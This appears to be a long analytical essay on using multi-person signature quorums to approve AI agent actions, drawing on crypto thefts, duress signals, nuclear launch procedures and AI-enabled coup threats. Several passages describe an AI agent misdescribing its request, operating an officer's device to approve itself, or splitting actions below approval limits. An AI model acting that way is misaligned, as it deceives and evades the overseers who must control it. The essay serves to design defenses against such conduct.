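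Chu and colleagues note that hidden messages remain possible if the dictator doesn't send last or sees only the finished signature. The result also doesn't apply to a multisignature, because each officer controls the randomness in her own signature. A company that wants hidden duress signals should therefore prefer a multisignature to FROST, especially if one of the five officers could be a coercer.

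The earlier conclusion that no test on a signature can distinguish willing officers from a thief applies only to devices running the normal program and auditors who have only public information. With a secret agreed beforehand, an officer can use a hidden signal in the signature to tell its intended recipient something about the circumstances of signing. The absence of a signal is weaker evidence. If officers under threat would send the signal half the time, its absence only halves the odds that someone coerced them.

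### Boomerang's random delay

In February, bitryonix (2026) proposed *Boomerang*, a way of storing bitcoin that combines secret alarms with an unpredictable wait. It exists as proof-of-concept code. Five people hold the keys and all five must take part in a withdrawal:

1. During setup, each person memorizes a set of five countries and gives encrypted personal details to a rescue service.
2. When someone requests a withdrawal, each person chooses countries on a separate device. The memorized set means that all is well. Any other choice secretly alerts the rescue service, and the procedure continues as normal.
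3. Each person's secure card picks a random number of steps from a range that its owner set privately, for instance six months' to a year's worth.
4. The cards exchange signed messages until every card has reached its number. The devices ask for the countries again at unpredictable times along the way.
5. The cards then sign the withdrawal together.

After a date agreed at setup, perhaps two years away, the owners can spend the money with ordinary keys and no delay.

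A kidnapper cannot know how long to hold the victims, and each new check is another chance to raise the alarm. But a delay of months, while suitable for long-term savings, is too long for a company that has to move its stored funds this week. Under the 5-of-5 rule, one lost card can also block all transactions until the ordinary keys become usable. Each card has a backup, but when a reader asked about recovery, bitryonix replied that the method for activating the backup did not exist yet.

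### Nobody can prove they have forgotten a secret

*A design bar for coercion-resistant custody, and where duress features land against it*, an August 2026 proposal by the pseudonymous user1, warns that some protective features could get the holder killed. Its argument starts from the fact that people can prove they know a secret key by signing with it, but cannot prove they have no copy left anywhere.

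Suppose thieves force a man to give them a key that will work in three days, while he could move the money in one day. If they release him, he may move it before they can. He can promise that he has no other key, but he can't prove it, so the thieves have a reason to kill him. user1 concludes that a design should leave attackers either no way to succeed or an immediate one, and never one slower than the victim's.

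A PIN that erases a wallet fails this test, because manufacturers tell customers to keep a backup and attackers can read the same instructions. A friend who can cancel the theft also fails if they are in the same house, since the thieves then have "a second victim". A co-signer whom the thieves cannot reach passes, because harming the holder would not remove the obstacle. The argument is mainly theoretical. user1 also analysed a public registry of 352 physical attacks, but warns that the registry depends on media reports and gives only a rough indication.

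*Boomerang* may itself fail the test. Attackers who obtained the ordinary keys could use them only after the agreed date, and the owners could move the money before then. bitryonix expects the uncertainty to deter attackers, but that would not help a victim they had already captured.

The same danger would arise if the company delayed its policy changes and only the finance director could cancel hers. Her captors would have a reason to hold her until the delay ended, or to kill her. The company should give the power to cancel to several people in different places and make this widely known.

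### A signal that nobody sends or acts on

An officer who fears dismissal may never use a duress signal, even one that is well hidden cryptographically. If the chief executive pressures three people to approve a policy change and it fails, he will suspect those three. The officer may also not think of the pressure as coercion, because it is easy to explain away a remark that the board needs this tonight, or that the last person in her job was "not a team player".

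Someone must also receive the signal and be able to act on it. If the authenticator is an administrator who reports to the chief executive, the alarm goes to the person who caused it. An independent authenticator needs the power to stop the gate, since a warning email would arrive too late if the gate acts within minutes. The attackers near Le Mans stayed for only 40 minutes, so a rescue service would have had less than that to alert the police and get them to the house. *Crypto-kidnappings* (Bayard, 2026) reports that France announced a plan in July to improve intelligence and police coordination against these attacks. Even with faster police, the company would need its own way to stop the change.

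### Delay, protected refusals and outside members

A two-day wait between the last signature and the policy change would be much longer than most people could hold an officer's family hostage unnoticed. It would also give an officer time to consult a lawyer or change her mind. Coercers can try to avoid the wait by declaring an emergency, so the company's emergency procedure should let officers restrict the agent, for example by switching it off, but never give it new powers.

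A delay does little to protect an officer from pressure by a superior who will still be her superior in two days. She needs to know that she can refuse without losing her job. The company could adopt a rule that she need not give a reason, and that nobody may dismiss or demote her within a year of a refusal without the consent of an outside body. The rule must also protect her place on the list of approvers. Otherwise the chief executive could leave her in her job but replace her on the list with somebody more compliant.

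Keeping refusals secret would protect her further. A threshold signature would generally hide who refused, although the coordinating software can identify the devices that took part. Incoercible signatures could hide refusals even from a chief executive who demands to see every signature. All five officers would send signatures that pass the public check, and the authenticator would count the genuine ones and announce only whether there were at least three. If the change failed, the chief executive would know that at least three officers had refused, but not which ones.

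Secrecy would also make it harder for officers to warn one another. The approval service could circulate a refusing officer's reason without her name and send her name only to an outside auditor, but in a group of five, the others might still guess who wrote it.

The most direct protection is to include signers whom the chief executive cannot dismiss. If the company required at least one of the three signatures to come from an outsider, pressure on its own staff would no longer be enough. Outsiders who live elsewhere would also be harder for kidnappers to reach, and those in another country would be harder for a single government to compel. But an outsider who depends on the company for most of her income can be as vulnerable as an employee. A fixed term and fee would help, provided someone other than the chief executive decides whether to renew them. She would also need enough technical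 help to understand the request, and that help should not come only from the people who want her signature.

After the company has made a change, the auditor can interview the three officers separately and ask whether anyone pressured them to sign. An officer who still reports to the chief executive may not answer candidly, so it is worth asking her again after she has left the company.

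## Whether the approval still covers what is done

Suppose three officers read, understood and freely signed the policy change on Monday, and the gate installs it on Thursday. By then the company may have cancelled the storage migration. The signatures will still verify, on Thursday or ten years later, because the check uses no trusted date and no information about the company on the day the gate acts. An officer who changes her mind cannot make her signature stop verifying, so the gate has to enforce any limit on how long it counts.

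### The Drift theft

Drift is a cryptocurrency exchange on the Solana blockchain. Any two of the five members of its Security Council could change its most powerful settings. On 1 April 2026, thieves used valid signatures from two members to take over the exchange. In a statement that day, which The Hacker News (2026) reported, Drift said the thieves had prepared for weeks and used transactions signed in advance. Drift said they had not exploited a flaw in its programs, and that it had no evidence that anyone had stolen seed phrases, the lists of words from which wallets compute private keys.

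A Solana transaction normally contains the hash of a recent block, and OtterSec's *Solana Multisig Security* (2025) explains that the network rejects the transaction once that hash is about 60 to 90 seconds old. For users who need longer, such as companies that keep customers' keys on offline machines, Solana offers durable nonces, which are unrelated to the secret nonces in FROST. The transaction then contains a number from an account on the blockchain instead of a block hash, and it stays valid until that number changes. Running the transaction changes the number, so nobody can run it twice. A signer who regrets signing can cancel only if whoever controls the account changes the number before the transaction runs. Solana's *Durable Nonces*, a course for programmers, recommends the feature for shared accounts because one person can sign and others can confirm later.

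BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs the theft from blockchain records and Drift's timeline:

1. On 23 March, four durable nonce accounts appeared. Two were linked to council members and two belonged to the thieves. At least two members had by then signed transactions that the thieves could keep.
2. On 27 March, Drift moved to a new council account because a member was changing. This made the stored signatures useless, but by 30 March the thieves apparently had the two they needed from the new council.
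3. On 1 April, about a minute after Drift made a routine test withdrawal, the thieves submitted two stored transactions roughly two seconds apart. The first proposed handing control to the thieves and recorded one approval. The second added the other approval and carried out the handover.
4. The thieves then made the exchange accept a nearly worthless token of their own as collateral, at a price they set, and loosened the withdrawal limits. They took out real assets in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

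The handover took effect at once because the new council account had no delay. According to Range, a security company, the change on 27 March had removed an earlier delay. BlockSec estimated the loss at $285.3 million, and Drift (2026) later put it at $295.4 million.

It is still unclear what the two members saw when they signed. BlockSec, writing two days after the theft, attributed the signatures to phishing or misleading requests. The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* (2026) reports Drift's findings that people posing as a trading firm had spent six months getting to know its staff, meeting them at conferences and depositing $1 million on the exchange. They may have infected one contributor's device through shared code and another's through a test version of an app. If so, the members may have seen harmless requests, as Bybit's executives did, but Drift has not established this. In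 June, Drift (2026) reported that the security company Mandiant had attributed the attack to a North Korean group.

OtterSec had described the danger of stored signatures 13 months earlier. It advised teams to check that no signer has a durable nonce account, then collect signatures one at a time and wait two minutes after each. Any hidden transaction would then either show up on the blockchain or expire. But the check finds only nonce accounts that the signer's own key controls, so an attacker could ask a signer to sign a transaction that uses the attacker's nonce account.

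Solana may eventually remove durable nonces. According to EconoTimes' *Solana Draft Would End Durable Nonces No Earlier Than May 5, 2027* (2026), a draft proposal from November would remove them mainly to simplify the network's rules. No date is set for a decision on the proposal.

### Single-use numbers, deadlines and clocks

A single-use number in each request stops anyone from using an approval twice. It did not help Drift, because the thieves needed each transaction only once. A deadline would have limited how long they could hold the signatures before using them.

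Suppose each of the company's five officers carelessly signs the same harmful change once a year, at a random moment. If signatures never expire, an attacker who stores them will have the necessary three by the end of the year. If a deadline requires three signatures within the same 15 minutes, the attacker's chance of getting them that year is about one in 41 million. But attackers can often choose when to ask. At Bybit, all three executives were approving the same routine transfer, so a short deadline might not have stopped the thieves.

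Deadlines also make single-use numbers easier to manage. Under a draft in Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the network keeps a record of each transaction only until its deadline, after which the deadline alone prevents reuse. The company's gate could likewise discard each number once its deadline has passed.

The gate needs a trustworthy clock to enforce a deadline. In Schrock's EP-QUORUM draft, each officer signs a statement that includes its time of issue, but the approval service writes that time. A dishonest service could put next month's date on a statement, get an officer to sign it today and keep it until then. The gate can prevent this by choosing the request's random number itself and rejecting any signature that arrives more than 15 minutes later by its own clock. Nobody can sign an unpredictable number before it exists, so the signature cannot be older than the request. An auditor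 who doesn't trust the gate's clock would also want an outside timestamping service to sign a hash of the approval when the gate receives it, to show that the approval existed by then.

EP-QUORUM has a separate time window, which by default allows at most 15 minutes between the first signature and any later one. Schrock wants to give an attacker less time to compromise a remaining approver after others have signed. The window doesn't limit the time between the last signature and the action, so a service could collect three signatures in ten minutes and act on them a month later. The gate must therefore check for expiry separately.

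### Withdrawing an approval before it takes effect

An officer's withdrawal of her approval takes effect only if the gate checks for withdrawals just before it acts. The withdrawal is a second signed message, and the first signature still verifies after she sends it. If a network failure or a dishonest approval service keeps the second message from reaching the gate, the change will go ahead. The gate should therefore refuse to act when it can't get an up-to-date list of withdrawals.

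In Schrock's scheme, an officer who refuses a request signs the word "denied" together with it, and nobody can later turn that authorization into an approval. Schrock also warns that checking old signatures offline does not show whether the approvers' keys are still valid.

When Drift changed its council, it accidentally cancelled every signature the thieves had stored, but this set them back only about three days. Cancelling signatures gives little protection if the same people can be misled again.

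A waiting period also helps signers who do not know they have anything to withdraw. If Drift had required a two-day wait before control changed hands, all five members could have seen the proposal and asked why an unknown address was about to take control of the exchange. When it reopens, Drift plans to delay critical administrative actions and send real-time alerts about them. It will also disable durable nonces for signers and require them to check each transaction outside the main signing page. The alerts should reach members who have not signed, since whatever misled the signers may also hide the alerts from them.

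However, a waiting period means the gate acts on an older approval. If an engineer tightened a rule in the policy file on Tuesday, Thursday's replacement would erase that correction. To prevent this, the request could include a hash of the current policy file, which the gate would compare with the file just before replacing it. If the hashes differed, the officers would have to approve the change again. This works only for facts that a computer can check. The gate would not detect that the company had cancelled the migration unless someone recorded the cancellation where the gate could read it.

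### Proving who signed first

The order of approvals sometimes matters. The company may want its general counsel to sign last, after the chief technology officer and the head of security have approved the technical details. EP-QUORUM has an optional chain for this purpose. Until September 2026, each officer's statement contained a hash of the previous officer's, which was supposed to prove the order in which they signed.

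It did not, because the hash covered the statement but not the signature on it. A dishonest service could write all three statements before anyone signed:

1. It writes the chief technology officer's statement and hashes it.
2. It puts that hash in the head of security's statement, then puts a hash of the second statement in the general counsel's.
3. It gets the general counsel to sign first, then the head of security, then the chief technology officer.
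4. It presents the approvals in the required order, with the false times it wrote in the statements.

Every signature and every hash would pass the check, even though the general counsel had signed before either technical review.

In the September revision, Schrock acknowledged the flaw and changed what each officer signs. Each statement after the first now contains a hash of the previous officer's completed approval, including the signature. The service cannot write the general counsel's statement until the head of security has signed, because it cannot predict that signature. Unpredictability is also why a fresh random number from the gate can show that a signature is recent. Replacing the head of security's signature with another valid one would change the hash, so the general counsel would have to sign again. Old chains fail the new check, and only new signatures can repair them.

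The repaired chain proves the order of the approvals but not when they were given. The general counsel might have signed one second after the head of security or a year later. The chain also does not show that she saw the earlier approval or understood it. Schrock has no formal proof of the new design yet. The three programs that test it came from the same team, so their agreement is weak evidence that the design is right.

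Schrock recommends showing earlier decisions to later approvers in high-value cases, partly because this makes it harder for a dishonest service to give each approver a different account. But seeing earlier decisions also makes it harder for later approvers to judge independently. The company can get both this protection and independent judgment if the officers seal their first judgments before the ordered signing begins.

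### Permission given in advance

An AI agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon, so its users often give it a standing approval, meaning permission in advance for a class of actions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Shell commands are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

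Many of these rules allow far more than they seem to. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or run other commands, so Anthropic treats the two as practically equivalent. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so between about half and nearly all of the people with a rule had in effect approved everything.

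A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. While auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, is on, it ignores the broadest rules because they would let commands skip it.

These are mostly individual programmers' choices, so they do not show how often a quorum of officers would sign a similar rule. If three officers signed one, their signatures would be evidence that they approved the rule, not that they had considered any particular command. If the agent later used Python to delete the backups, the auditor should report that the agent chose the deletion under a standing approval.

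Standing approvals also outlast the reasons for them, as Axie DAO's forgotten permission did at Ronin. An expiry date would have closed the route the thief used, even if nobody revoked the permission.

### Plans and actions made of small steps

A signed plan has a similar gap if the agent works out the details later. The officers might approve "move the records to new storage and remove the old copies" before the agent has written any commands. The agent could then delete the old copies before checking the new ones, which the wording permits but the officers would not have accepted. The plan constrains the agent much more if it contains conditions the gate can test, such as a list of folders and a rule that no deletion may begin until a separate program has compared the copies.

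An agent can also do something large through steps that each look acceptable. If payments over $10,000 need a quorum, 50 payments of $9,900 would move $495,000 without one. A daily limit on total payments would catch this if it covers all of the company's agents together. Otherwise, ten agents could each stay below the limit.

Permissions are harder to add up than payments. Suppose that on Monday the officers let the agent create accounts for other programs, when those accounts cannot reach the backups. On Thursday they let all such accounts manage storage, including the backups. Each change might have a good reason, but together they give the agent control of the backups. The trusted display should therefore show the officers both which lines of the policy would change and what the agent would then be able to do.

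At Drift, a single approval signed by the council authorized the handover, which gave the thieves the power to change the collateral rules and withdrawal limits without asking the council again. The company's policy change could have the same effect, because the new policy determines which of the agent's later actions need approval.

### The cost of exact approval

The surest way to tie people to an action is to have them approve its exact contents just before it happens. But if the storage migration takes 400 commands and three officers each spend two minutes on every command, the reviews would take 40 hours of the officers' time, and their attention would probably decline long before the end. People who tire of such requests also look for ways around them. According to Anthropic, the company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the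 checks entirely.

One broad approval would take minutes but leave the agent to choose all 400 commands. A compromise is to approve a narrow class of commands for the length of the migration and require exact approval for anything outside it. The officers might let the agent copy up to a fixed amount of data between two named folders until Friday, but not delete anything or change its own permissions. If 390 of the commands fit those limits, reviewing the other ten would take the officers one hour in total.

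The limits have to describe effects the gate can measure. "Routine migration work" leaves the agent to decide what counts as routine, but the gate can check whether an action fits "copy from folder A to folder B." Even then, the agent could copy a harmful file, so a signature on the narrower rule isn't evidence that the officers examined each file.

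## Which gaps matter for which AI actions

The company cannot use every safeguard for every request, and most safeguards work much better against some threats than others. Before it adopts hardware keys, outside signers or a waiting period, it has to decide which threat it most wants to prevent. The table ranks the missing facts for five threats.

| Threat | Decisive fact | Next in importance | Hardly matters |
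|---|---|---|---|
| An outside thief | The holders used their own keys | Their screens showed the real action | Whether the signers have different interests |
| An honest mistake | The signers understood the action and checked it separately | Their screens showed its full effects | Whether a holder lent a key to a competent colleague |
| An AI system that misdescribes its request | The signers read a description computed from the action itself | The AI system could not operate their devices | Whether the signers were free to refuse |
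| A leader who uses AI to take power | The signers are different people with separate interests who can safely refuse | The leader cannot replace them or bypass the gate | Whether the signers understood the action |
| A state that compels the signers | No single state can reach enough of them | The state cannot have the gate altered | Whether the signers paid attention |

### Why the order changes with the threat

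An outside thief usually has no allies among the signers, so the auditor mainly needs to know whether the holders used their own keys. Five employees of one company defend against such a thief about as well as five people from different organizations, provided that a single break-in can't reach several of their keys, as one did at Ronin.

Accurate screens matter more once the keys are safe. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance each year of copying enough keys and a 2% chance of taking over the approval page. Hardware tokens that cut the first risk to 0.1% would reduce the total risk from about 12% to about 2%. Even better tokens would then barely reduce it further, so the company should spend its money on the display. Bybit's thieves did not need to control any keys because they could change what the key holders saw.

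When the danger comes from an honest mistake, it hardly matters who used the key. If the finance director lent her token to an engineer who understands storage systems, the audit record would be false, but the company might be more likely to catch a bad policy. To catch such a mistake, the company needs someone who can recognize the danger to check for it without relying on the other reviewers.

Extra signers add little protection against a misleading AI system if they all read its summary. Their freedom to refuse doesn't help either, since the summary gives them no reason to refuse. The company should also make sure the AI system can't approve its own request by operating an officer's computer.

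A leader's loyal supporters may understand exactly what they are signing and still sign it. Three careful loyalists are therefore a weaker check than three less careful outsiders who would refuse to help. Understanding matters again if the leader has to deceive the signers about the purpose of a change.

Signers under a court order may also understand the action perfectly. Putting them in different countries helps only if the state can't bypass them, for example by getting a court to order the company to remove the signature check from the gate. The company would be better protected if the action itself required the key shares. It could, for instance, encrypt a file the agent needs so that nobody can open it until three holders' devices help decrypt it.

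### Two people for each biometric match

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires a two-person check on remote biometric identification, mainly to guard against mistakes. This technology identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organization may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule takes effect on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

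This wording requires different people, separate checks and some understanding, which matter most for catching mistakes. It doesn't require signatures. Recital 73, an explanatory passage in the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to work for the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator. It also suggests that automatic log entries could be enough to record the two checks. These choices are reasonable if the danger is a false match, but they would do little to stop an employer who wanted its staff to "identify" a particular person.

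The check also depends on the reviewers judging independently. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, two independent reviewers will both confirm 4%. If both first see the software's similarity score, and it determines their answers in half the cases, they will both confirm 12%. Hiding the score until both have decided would therefore be an easy improvement.

*Article 14* exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. Police looking for an armed suspect may not have time for a second check. But a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exemption may remove the check where mistakes are hardest to undo.

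*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that every record contains two names, but a regulator would have to plant false matches to learn whether the two people catch them.

### Nuclear launch orders and Major Hering's question

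In 1973 Harold Hering, a US Air Force major training to launch nuclear missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president", according to Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn’t Sane?* The Air Force told him he did not need to know. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports that he said he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The Air Force removed him from the course, and after two years of appeals he had to leave the service.

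The launch procedure checks who gave the order. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King’s Weapons*, describes how it works:

1. The president reads out a code from a card, which confirms his identity to a military command centre. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, he does not need anyone's agreement.
2. The command centre sends the launch crews an encrypted message of about 150 characters, containing the strike plan, authentication codes and codes that unlock the missiles.
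3. Each crew of two compares the authentication codes with a card from a locked safe.
4. The crews turn their keys at the appointed time. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews, and the missiles launch if any two crews vote to launch.

The crews in their bunkers learn almost nothing about why the president gave the order. In a 2019 discussion summarized in Miller's *NTI Seminar*, the legal expert Ashley Nicolas said that the crews verify the president's identity but not the legality of the order. They are also unlikely to have the time, information or authority to judge its legality.

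The voting rule makes sense if the main worry is that an enemy has destroyed some of the crews, but it is a poor way to catch a bad order, because at least four of the five crews must refuse to stop a launch. If each crew independently had an even chance of refusing a bad order, the missiles would still launch 81% of the time. With a single crew, they would launch half the time.

Knight-Boyle concludes that the system is strong against unauthorized launches but relies on people to stop an illegal or mistaken order from the president. Senior officers at the command centre would have more context than the crews and could question an order that came without warning. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check with him or the secretary of state before carrying out a launch order, though Knight-Boyle notes that they would not have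 been obliged to obey Schlesinger. In *Authenticating the Authenticators*, Schneier (2011) concludes from Hering's case that "any chain of authentication ultimately rests on trust".

Requiring a second official to approve a launch also has problems. Knight-Boyle objects that a defense secretary, who owes the job to the president, would be a weak check, and that giving an unelected official a veto may be unconstitutional. The official might also be dead or unreachable during an attack, when the president could have less than ten minutes to decide. These objections are weaker for a first strike that nobody has to order within minutes. One bill introduced in 2025 would require Congress to approve first strikes. Another would require the defense secretary to certify that the order was valid and lawful.

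### Leaders who command AI systems

Hering could ask his question because the launch system needed people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) of the research organization Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this dependence on people for someone trying to seize power. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI project could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that others would later use. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

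They recommend that AI projects enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to their most capable systems with several independent groups. Governments should buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier.

A quorum could support some of these checks. An AI company could require several people to sign before anyone removes a model's rules against helping with a coup, switches off the logs of how staff use it, or gives one person exclusive access. But getting five signatures is much easier than getting the help of the thousands of people a coup once needed, and the coup's leader may have chosen all five signers. At least one required signature should therefore come from someone he can't dismiss. The same rule should apply to changing the list of signers or lowering the threshold, because otherwise he could change the quorum first and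 then the model.

Signatures are much weaker evidence about secret loyalties. Signers who approve a model's release can't detect a hidden loyalty by reading a description of the model, even an accurate one. They would have to rely on an audit by people who had access to the model and its training records and did not answer to the leader.

### What could show compliance with the US-China understanding

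On 20 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The scope is unclear. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as referring both to "any military decisions" and to AI acting alone in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a skirmish might violate a rule about any military decision but not a rule about major actions.

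Voice of America reported in November that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a week after Bessent spoke, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

Suppose each country required three of five officers to sign every strike that an AI system proposed, and later showed the other country the signatures. The signatures would prove very little, because the government that wants to look compliant would also enrol the officers, command them, and build the gate that checks for their signatures. It could even produce the signatures after an autonomous strike.

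The countries could rule out backdating by giving a neutral party a hash of each approval before the strike. If they sent hashes at fixed intervals, including dummy hashes when there was nothing to approve, the timing would not reveal an attack. The hashes would not reveal the targets either, as long as each approval included a secret random number. Inspectors could later check that particular approvals existed before the strike, but not that a person had thought about them.

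A more basic problem is that signatures are evidence only about the strikes that somebody signed, while a promise that AI will never act alone covers every strike. The other country would need an independent way to find strikes that nobody approved.

The pace of an operation could sometimes reveal a violation. If ten officers approved 1,000 strikes in an hour, they would have at most 36 seconds on average for each. At 100,000 strikes, they would have about a third of a second, which is too little to consider each one. A slower pace would not prove that they had considered any of them. A government could also argue that a commander who approved a broad class of targets that morning was "involved" in every strike, and it is unclear from Bessent's reported remarks whether that counts.

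The best evidence would probably come from inspectors who examined a weapon's control system and saw that the weapon did not fire without approval. Even this would cover only the system as it was that day, since its owner could change the software afterwards. Both militaries would also be reluctant to reveal so much about how their weapons work.

### Undoing, frequency, speed and visibility

The decision depends on both the threat and whether the company can undo the action. If the company can undo it completely, a single reviewer and a reliable log may be enough, because the company can reverse any mistake that a later check finds. To judge whether it can, the company has to consider everything the action would let an agent do before the reversal, such as deleting backups.

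Frequent requests tire reviewers, but they also let the company measure reviewers' attention by planting tests. At 20 requests a week, one test for every 50 requests would give the company about 21 tests a year. Standing approvals save time, but AWS recommends making high-risk operations ineligible for them or requiring fresh confirmation at set intervals.

Someone or something must also decide which requests need a quorum. AWS recommends fixed rules based on the type of operation and on warning signs such as its timing or an unusual number of requests. It advises against using a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent, because that material could lead the model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. This matters most when the threat is an AI system that misdescribes its requests, since the most useful false description would be one that avoided the quorum altogether.

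Some actions cannot wait for three people to approve them. One officer should be able to switch off an agent that is deleting files, because a mistaken shutdown might lose only a few hours' work. When reviewers do not respond in time, AWS recommends passing the request to someone else or falling back on a safe option, typically blocking it. But blocking is safe only if doing nothing is safe, and an AI system that protects a power grid from a failing line may have to act within a second. In that case, people can only approve the system's limits in advance, so their signatures would be evidence about those limits but not about what the system did.

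Outsiders can object to an action if they can see it. A bank's customers would soon notice if an agent closed their accounts, but not if it gained access to the bank's backups. Even a visible action can go unnoticed if nobody is looking. The Ronin withdrawals were visible on a public blockchain, yet Sky Mavis learned of them only after six days. For hidden actions, the company needs an outside signer or auditor to take the public's place.

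### What the five officers should do first

The company's policy change is rare, hidden from outsiders and impossible to undo fully, but it is not urgent. The agent wrote the request after the system had repeatedly refused it permission, so the most likely dangers are an honest mistake and a misleading description. The company should first show the officers a display generated from the policy itself, then have them record their judgments before seeing one another's. At two requests a year, this would take little of the officers' time. A two-day wait would also do little harm if the storage migration can be late.

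The finance director's spare token creates a different problem for each threat. A thief who breaks into her office could take two of the three keys needed. Only two people have a chance to catch a mistake, instead of the three the company expects. If the token went to the head of security, a chief executive trying to force an approval would only have to pressure one more employee. Giving it to an outsider whose signature is always required would protect against him far better.

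The priorities would change if the same agent could read all the staff's messages and the request were to let the chief executive search them. Even a perfect description of the request would not protect the staff if the five officers were afraid to refuse it. The company would need an outside signer and protection for officers who refuse before a better screen.

### Whether a weak quorum is better than none

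Even if a company does none of this, a bare 3-of-5 rule protects it against anyone acting alone and gives it a record that an administrator cannot quietly alter. The rule may also deter an insider, who would have to recruit two colleagues, but it is less likely to deter a foreign thief or an AI agent.

Collecting further evidence also has drawbacks. If three officers each spend an hour reviewing every request, two requests a year take six hours of staff time, but 20 requests a week take 60 hours a week. Records of how long officers read, whom they consulted and whether they refused are useful to an auditor, but an employer could use them to punish slow or uncooperative officers.

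Extra conditions also make the quorum less available. If each of the five signers is independently reachable 90% of the time, the company will be unable to get three signatures 0.9% of the time. If one of the five is an outsider who must always sign, that figure rises to 10.3%. If two of the five are outsiders and either can provide the required outside signature, it is 1.6%. A company that wants outside approval should therefore appoint at least two outsiders.

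Critics argue that weak oversight can be worse than none. Passi and Singh warn that approval prompts can give the appearance of supervision without the conditions that make it work. The people who click them may become "moral crumple zones", better placed to take the blame than to prevent the harm. Three officers who sign whatever they receive would be in this position if the policy change went wrong.

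The US missile force may once have had a lock of this kind. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, wrote that until 1977 the code that unlocked Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, which the crews knew. He also wrote that crew members slept on duty, despite the rule that two people must watch each other. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a missile. Blair cites a 1973 manual that says the switches are normally set to eight zeros, and a launch checklist with no step for entering another code. This evidence supports his account, though the claim that the zeros would have stayed in place during a real launch also rests on crew members' memories.

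When commanders decided to let one crew member sleep, they installed panels that required a code sent with the launch order. They had recognized that a rule people ignored could not replace a real lock. The case doesn't show that the old lock made a launch more likely than having no lock.

A weak quorum can do harm if managers feel protected by it and let agents make more dangerous requests. If the officers are as careless as Anthropic's testers, a 3-of-5 rule that ignores refusals stops only 2.0% of those requests, so an increase of just over 2% in their number would cancel the benefit. If each officer independently misses only 20%, the rule lets 5.8% through, and managers would have to allow about 17 times as many dangerous requests before the company was worse off. Nobody has measured how much extra risk managers take because a quorum exists.

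The argument about legitimacy is strongest when the threat is a leader. Suppose a chief executive can order a change that increases his own power, and the board reverses half of such orders. Now suppose the change needs signatures from three of five officers, and the board trusts those signatures enough to reverse only 20% of the changes they approve. If each officer independently has a 60% chance of giving in to him, he gets three signatures 68% of the time and succeeds about 55% of the time, slightly more than the 50% without a quorum. If each has a 30% chance of giving in, he succeeds only 13% of the time.

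These figures are invented, but they suggest that a quorum does harm when the signers nearly always comply and other people trust their approval anyway. If the board knew that the officers sign everything, their signatures would not reassure it, so the danger is greater when only insiders know. Abolishing the quorum would remove the false reassurance, but also the protection against a lone thief. The company can keep that protection and mislead fewer people by recording that "three enrolled keys signed" and reserving "three officers approved" for cases where it has evidence of their approval.
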